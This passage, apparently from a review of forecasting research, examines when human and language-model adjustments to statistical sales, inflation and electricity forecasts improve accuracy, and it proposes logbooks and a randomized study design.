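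A statistical correction worked better. It used past data to estimate how much weight to give each company's upward and downward adjustments. On the later data, it reduced the mean error of the retailer's upward-adjusted forecasts from 47.7 to 27.4 per cent, below the computer's 30.3. For the manufacturers' upward adjustments, it reduced the error from 42.5 to 32.9 per cent, about the same as the computer's 32.3. The manufacturers' downward adjustments needed almost no correction.

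In a simulation reported in *Formalizing judgemental adjustment of model-based forecasts*, Franses (2006) made 370 monthly forecasts of American inflation with a simple model, then adjusted them by fixed rules that used the latest change in a short-term interest rate. Adding 0.1 times the change improved accuracy by about 4 per cent, whether the rule applied only in unusual months or always. Adding 0.5 times the change increased the error by about 30 per cent when the rule applied only in unusual months and by about 90 per cent when it always applied. When Franses put the interest rate into the model, its estimated effect was 0.078, so the 0.5 rule overstated the effect about sixfold. He concludes that adjustments should be small and rare, but his results support keeping them small much better than keeping them rare.

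### What the adjuster knew

In McNees's study, adjustment helped most when forecasters had data that the model lacked. It improved 90 per cent of next-quarter forecasts of short-term interest rates, for which the models used quarterly data but forecasters could look up the current rate. It improved only 36 per cent of forecasts for imports and 46 per cent for business inventories, on which little reliable information was available. This fits what economists told Sims, that experts mainly know where the economy stands now. More current data is not the whole explanation, because adjustment also improved 74 per cent of profit forecasts, although profit figures appear late.

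Laboratory experiments have found similar results. Fildes and colleagues cite several in which people improved forecasts when they had reliable news of an event such as a promotion. Without such news, people often adjusted anyway because they saw patterns in random variation. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, participants kept adjusting even when the screen showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

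The field data also count against a common excuse, that the expected event did happen but came a month late. If this were usual, an upward adjustment made after a failed one would tend to be right, but 43 per cent of such adjustments were in the wrong direction too. Staff did best when they adjusted in the direction sales had just moved. Fildes and colleagues suggest that the event behind the adjustment had already begun to affect sales. If so, part of the benefit may have come from correcting a model that was slow to respond, which a lower discount factor or a monitor could also do.

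### Incentives and office politics

Some adjustments are not attempts to predict sales. Managers at all four companies said they wanted accurate forecasts, yet the pharmaceutical company preferred to forecast too high. The retailer's staff often confused forecasting demand with deciding how much to stock, and Fildes and colleagues think this confusion probably explains much of the bias there.

The sales example shows how this can mislead a researcher. With a forecast mean of 100, the buyer should order about 104 because missed sales lose more money than unsold units. If the buyer enters 104 in the forecast column, a researcher will find an upward bias of 4 units a week, even though the order is sensible. The error is using one number as both the forecast and the order, and training the buyer to be less optimistic would not correct it.

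The direction of such pressure varies. Fildes and colleagues cite an American survey in which 70 per cent of respondents preferred to forecast too low, and a British one that found no overall preference. In a study of a large multinational, 92 per cent of forecasters thought that office politics influenced their forecasts. Franses also mentions that adjustments may be politically motivated, because the model's forecast is inconvenient for a manager or a government minister.

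Researchers rarely observe these motives directly. They infer optimism from forecasts that are too high on average, but a manager who expects a promotion to succeed and one who wants to secure stock for it may enter the same figure. Asking managers for expected sales and desired stock separately would help distinguish the two motives.

### Why the verdict depends on the measure

The manufacturers' upward adjustments lowered the median error and raised the mean. The typical adjustment was useful, and a minority did great damage.

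Percentage errors also penalise high forecasts more than low ones. Suppose a promotion has a 60 per cent chance of raising sales from 100 to 200 units and otherwise has no effect. The model forecasts 100, and the manager always changes this to 200.

| Measure | Forecast of 100 | Forecast of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error in units | 60 | 40 |
| Mean percentage error | 30% | 40% |
| Median percentage error | 50% | 0% |

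The manager's adjustment is better by the first and third measures and worse by the second. A miss of 100 units is a 50 per cent error when sales are 200 but a 100 per cent error when they are 100. Percentage measures therefore make downward adjustments look better than upward ones. This effect can't explain the whole difference at the four companies, because the staff also got the direction right more often when they adjusted downward.

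How much adjustments appear to help depends as much on the baseline forecast as on the error measure. At the retailer, downward adjustments reduced the mean error from 40.9 to 28.5 per cent, but repeating the previous week's sales would have given 24.5 per cent. Fildes and colleagues found that none of the four companies had tuned its forecasting methods properly, so some adjustments may have corrected for a bad model.

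A better statistical forecast leaves staff less to correct, but they may add an effect that the model already includes. In the experiment *Humans vs Large Language Models* (2023), 123 business students forecast sales of 24 food products. For some products on promotion, the statistical forecast already allowed for the promotion. Overall, the students were not significantly more or less accurate with this better forecast than with a simpler one. When competitors' activity also favoured the product, their errors were 4.7 percentage points larger with the better forecast. They may have counted the promotion twice, though the products in the two conditions may also have differed in how hard they were to forecast.

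### Adjustments by language models

The same experiment also tested five language models on the task in August 2023. ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 2 did clearly worse than the students, while the other three models did not differ significantly from the students. Those models are now several generations old.

Later studies test whether a language model can improve a statistical forecast when it also receives relevant information in words or figures. Ashok, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, used 71 types of task in which a short text is essential to the forecast, such as a notice that past zeros in a series were due to maintenance. The language model received a full forecast distribution and corrected either its median or each simulated path. The score compares the whole distribution with the outcome, and lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, correcting each path, improved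 one statistical model's score from 0.492 to 0.110 and a weaker one's from 0.636 to 0.217. The final error was therefore about twice as large when the same language model, given the same texts, started from the weaker forecast. Some small language models made the forecasts worse.

Ashok and colleagues also had language models explain how the text should affect the forecast before forecasting. Even the strongest models sometimes explained this correctly but didn't improve the forecast much. Judging the direction of an adjustment and judging its size are thus separate skills for language models, as they are for people. However, the texts in these tasks are relevant and true by design, so the results don't show how well a language model would handle the rumours and sales targets that reach a real forecaster.

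*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) tested adjustment on electricity prices, electricity demand and shop sales. A statistical model forecast each series from its own past. A language model then judged whether each outside factor, such as the weather or a promotion, would raise or lower the outcome, and chose a numerical adjustment. Squared error fell by 6 to 29 per cent on the seven datasets.

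This gain shows that the outside factors were useful, but not that adjustment is the best way to use them. Kwon and colleagues also put the factors directly into the statistical model. The table shows the squared errors for two electricity markets, first with accurate timing and then with one factor shifted by 12 hours.

| Market and timing | No outside factors | Adjustment by language model | Factors in the statistical model |
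|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic, accurate | 25.1 | 19.7 | 15.9 |
| Nordic, shifted | 25.1 | 21.5 | 25.0 |
| German, accurate | 224 | 159 | 73 |
| German, shifted | 224 | 186 | 196 |

When the data were reliable, the statistical model used them better. When one factor was badly misaligned, the language model lost less accuracy because it more often treated that factor as having no effect. On three other datasets, which Kwon and colleagues chose because adding the factors to the statistical model had not helped, adjustment reduced squared error by 3 to 7 per cent. Judgement seems most useful for information that is unreliable or that the statistical model cannot easily learn to use. A clean, regular record of promotions is better included in the statistical model.

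The travel company Trip.com has tried a similar system on ticket sales. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that revisions by a language model reduced the mean percentage error over the 2026 Spring Festival from 263 to 33 per cent. The test covers a single air route, and the baseline had no holiday calendar. The language model replaced the baseline's holiday forecasts with daily figures from the previous year's festival, a seasonal pattern that an ordinary model could have included. Over a horizon of 126 days, the revised forecasts had a lower percentage error than Prophet, a standard method that did know the holidays (18.9 against 27.3 per cent), but a slightly higher average error measured in tickets.

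In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants improved on a language model's stock orders, and their largest changes often came just after a jump in demand. They changed orders rather than forecasts, but the timing resembles that of a feedback intervention.

### What these studies leave untested

None of these studies tests an intervention in West and Harrison's sense, and the earlier demonstrations on heart surgery patients and web traffic did not isolate its effect on accuracy.

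The sales example shows why the existing records can't settle the matter. Suppose the manager expects a rise of 25 units because a competitor is leaving. The table gives the total four-week forecast error, ignoring noise, if sales rise to 130 and if they stay at 100.

| Treatment | Total error if sales go to 130 | Total error if sales stay at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 88.6 | 0 |
| Override to 125 in the first week only | 63.6 | 25 |
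| Added uncertainty, with no expected rise | 39.0 | 0 |
| Intervention with mean 25 and variance 100 | 6.5 | 32.5 |

The override and the intervention give the same forecast, 125, in the first week. Fildes and colleagues analysed only forecasts for the next period, so their data could not distinguish the two methods. The economists in McNees's study adjusted their models' forecasts up to two years ahead, which comes closer to an intervention. However, McNees had only point forecasts, with no stated uncertainty.

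Recent machine-made adjustments don't fill the gap. Trip.com's system attaches a confidence such as 0.7 to each revision but does not use that number to widen the forecast. Ashok and colleagues scored whole distributions, but each task ended after one forecast, so their results can't show how quickly a model recovers from a bad correction.

Some of the evidence on overrides also applies to interventions. A manager whose overrides are too optimistic will probably also expect too large a rise when intervening. A company with a record of past adjustments can correct for this by regressing the model's errors on them. Suppose the errors averaged 0.6 times the manager's adjustment, with a remaining variance of 125. For a new adjustment of 25 units, the mean of the shock should then be 15. Subtracting the routine forecast variance of 25 from the 125 leaves a variance of 100 for the shock.

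Automatically correcting a manager's judgements works only while the manager's habits stay the same. Fildes and colleagues warn that people who know their judgements will be corrected may put less effort into them, or exaggerate them to cancel out the correction.

### Logbooks

Such a calculation needs records, and in 2006 Franses proposed that forecasters keep them in a logbook. He wanted it to preserve what experts know, show which models need constant adjustment, and allow a fair assessment of the experts. The Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis had been keeping detailed minutes of its adjustments since 1999.

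Franses writes the adjusted forecast as

$$f = \hat{y} + F_y\,F_z\,(Z\pi)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's forecast and $Z\pi$ is the proposed adjustment, made up of outside information $Z$ and its weight $\pi$. The two factors $F_y$ and $F_z$ lie between 0 and 1. The first is close to 1 when the model's forecast is outside the range the expert finds plausible, and the second when the outside information is unusual enough to matter. The logbook records the ranges behind both factors, the information and the weight. For inflation, an entry might say that the expert distrusts forecasts more than two standard deviations from zero, considers only large changes in interest rates, and adds a tenth of the change.

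The formula makes an expert's reasoning explicit enough to test on past data, as Franses did in his simulation. But it triggers an adjustment only when the model's forecast looks odd, and the sales manager who hears about a competitor has reason to change a forecast of 100 that looks normal. The formula also produces a single number. Franses recognised this limit and called for uncertainty bounds around adjusted forecasts, probably by simulation, whereas a Bayesian intervention supplies such bounds directly.

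Three of the four companies that Fildes and colleagues studied had forecasting software with a place for notes, but staff used it so erratically that they could not use the notes to explain past adjustments. Fildes and colleagues recommend having staff choose from a standard list of reasons. Liao and colleagues' system records revisions automatically. It accepts a revision only when it comes with evidence and a stated confidence, and nobody can overwrite the baseline forecast.

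Records of past adjustments can also mislead. Kwon and colleagues gave their language model a memory of past adjustments. When it stored every adjustment as made, accuracy rose on some datasets and fell on others. Storing only those that had beaten the baseline did not reliably help either, and on shop sales it left the squared error 59 per cent above that of the unadjusted forecast. An adjustment can improve a forecast by luck. If a promotion and bad weather coincide, for example, the forecaster may misjudge both effects and still get the total right because the errors cancel out.

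Forecasts improved when the language model reconsidered each case after the outcome was known. It proposed four other interpretations of the outside factors, calculated the adjustment each would have produced, and stored the best one if it beat the baseline. This reduced squared error by an average of 12 per cent compared with having no memory. Kwon and colleagues point out that the chosen interpretation may still be wrong about the causes. For human forecasters, the result suggests regularly reviewing logbook entries and keeping the original entry unchanged beside any later explanation.

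### Separating the information from the method

A study of Bayesian intervention would have to test separately whether the manager's news was useful and whether changing the model's state was the best way to use it. Existing studies combine these two questions.

1. For each event, assign two managers at random. One receives the news and the other sees only the sales history and the model's forecast.
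2. Before the outcome, each manager states an expected change, its uncertainty and its starting week.
3. From each entry, the company calculates all four treatments in the table above, and a fifth forecast from a model that includes the news as a predictor, where past data allow.
4. The company scores every forecast distribution over several weeks, and includes news that turned out to be false.

Comparing the two managers under the same treatment measures the value of the news. Comparing treatments for the same manager measures the value of the method and needs no extra events, because a computer can run every method on the same entry.

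*Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a pharmaceutical sales forecasting system, compares stages in a similar way. It keeps the baseline, machine, adjusted and published forecasts, and compares each one's score with the previous one's on the same products, dates and horizons. It also warns against ranking reviewers by their errors, since the best reviewer may get the hardest cases. Assigning cases at random removes that problem. The company should also choose at random which forecast sets the order, because the stock ordered limits the sales recorded.

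If adjustment really improves 62 per cent of forecasts, as in McNees's data, a company would need about 130 independent cases for such a study to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the rate differs from one half. At ten adjustments a month, collecting them would take more than a year, and longer if several adjustments depend on the same promotion.
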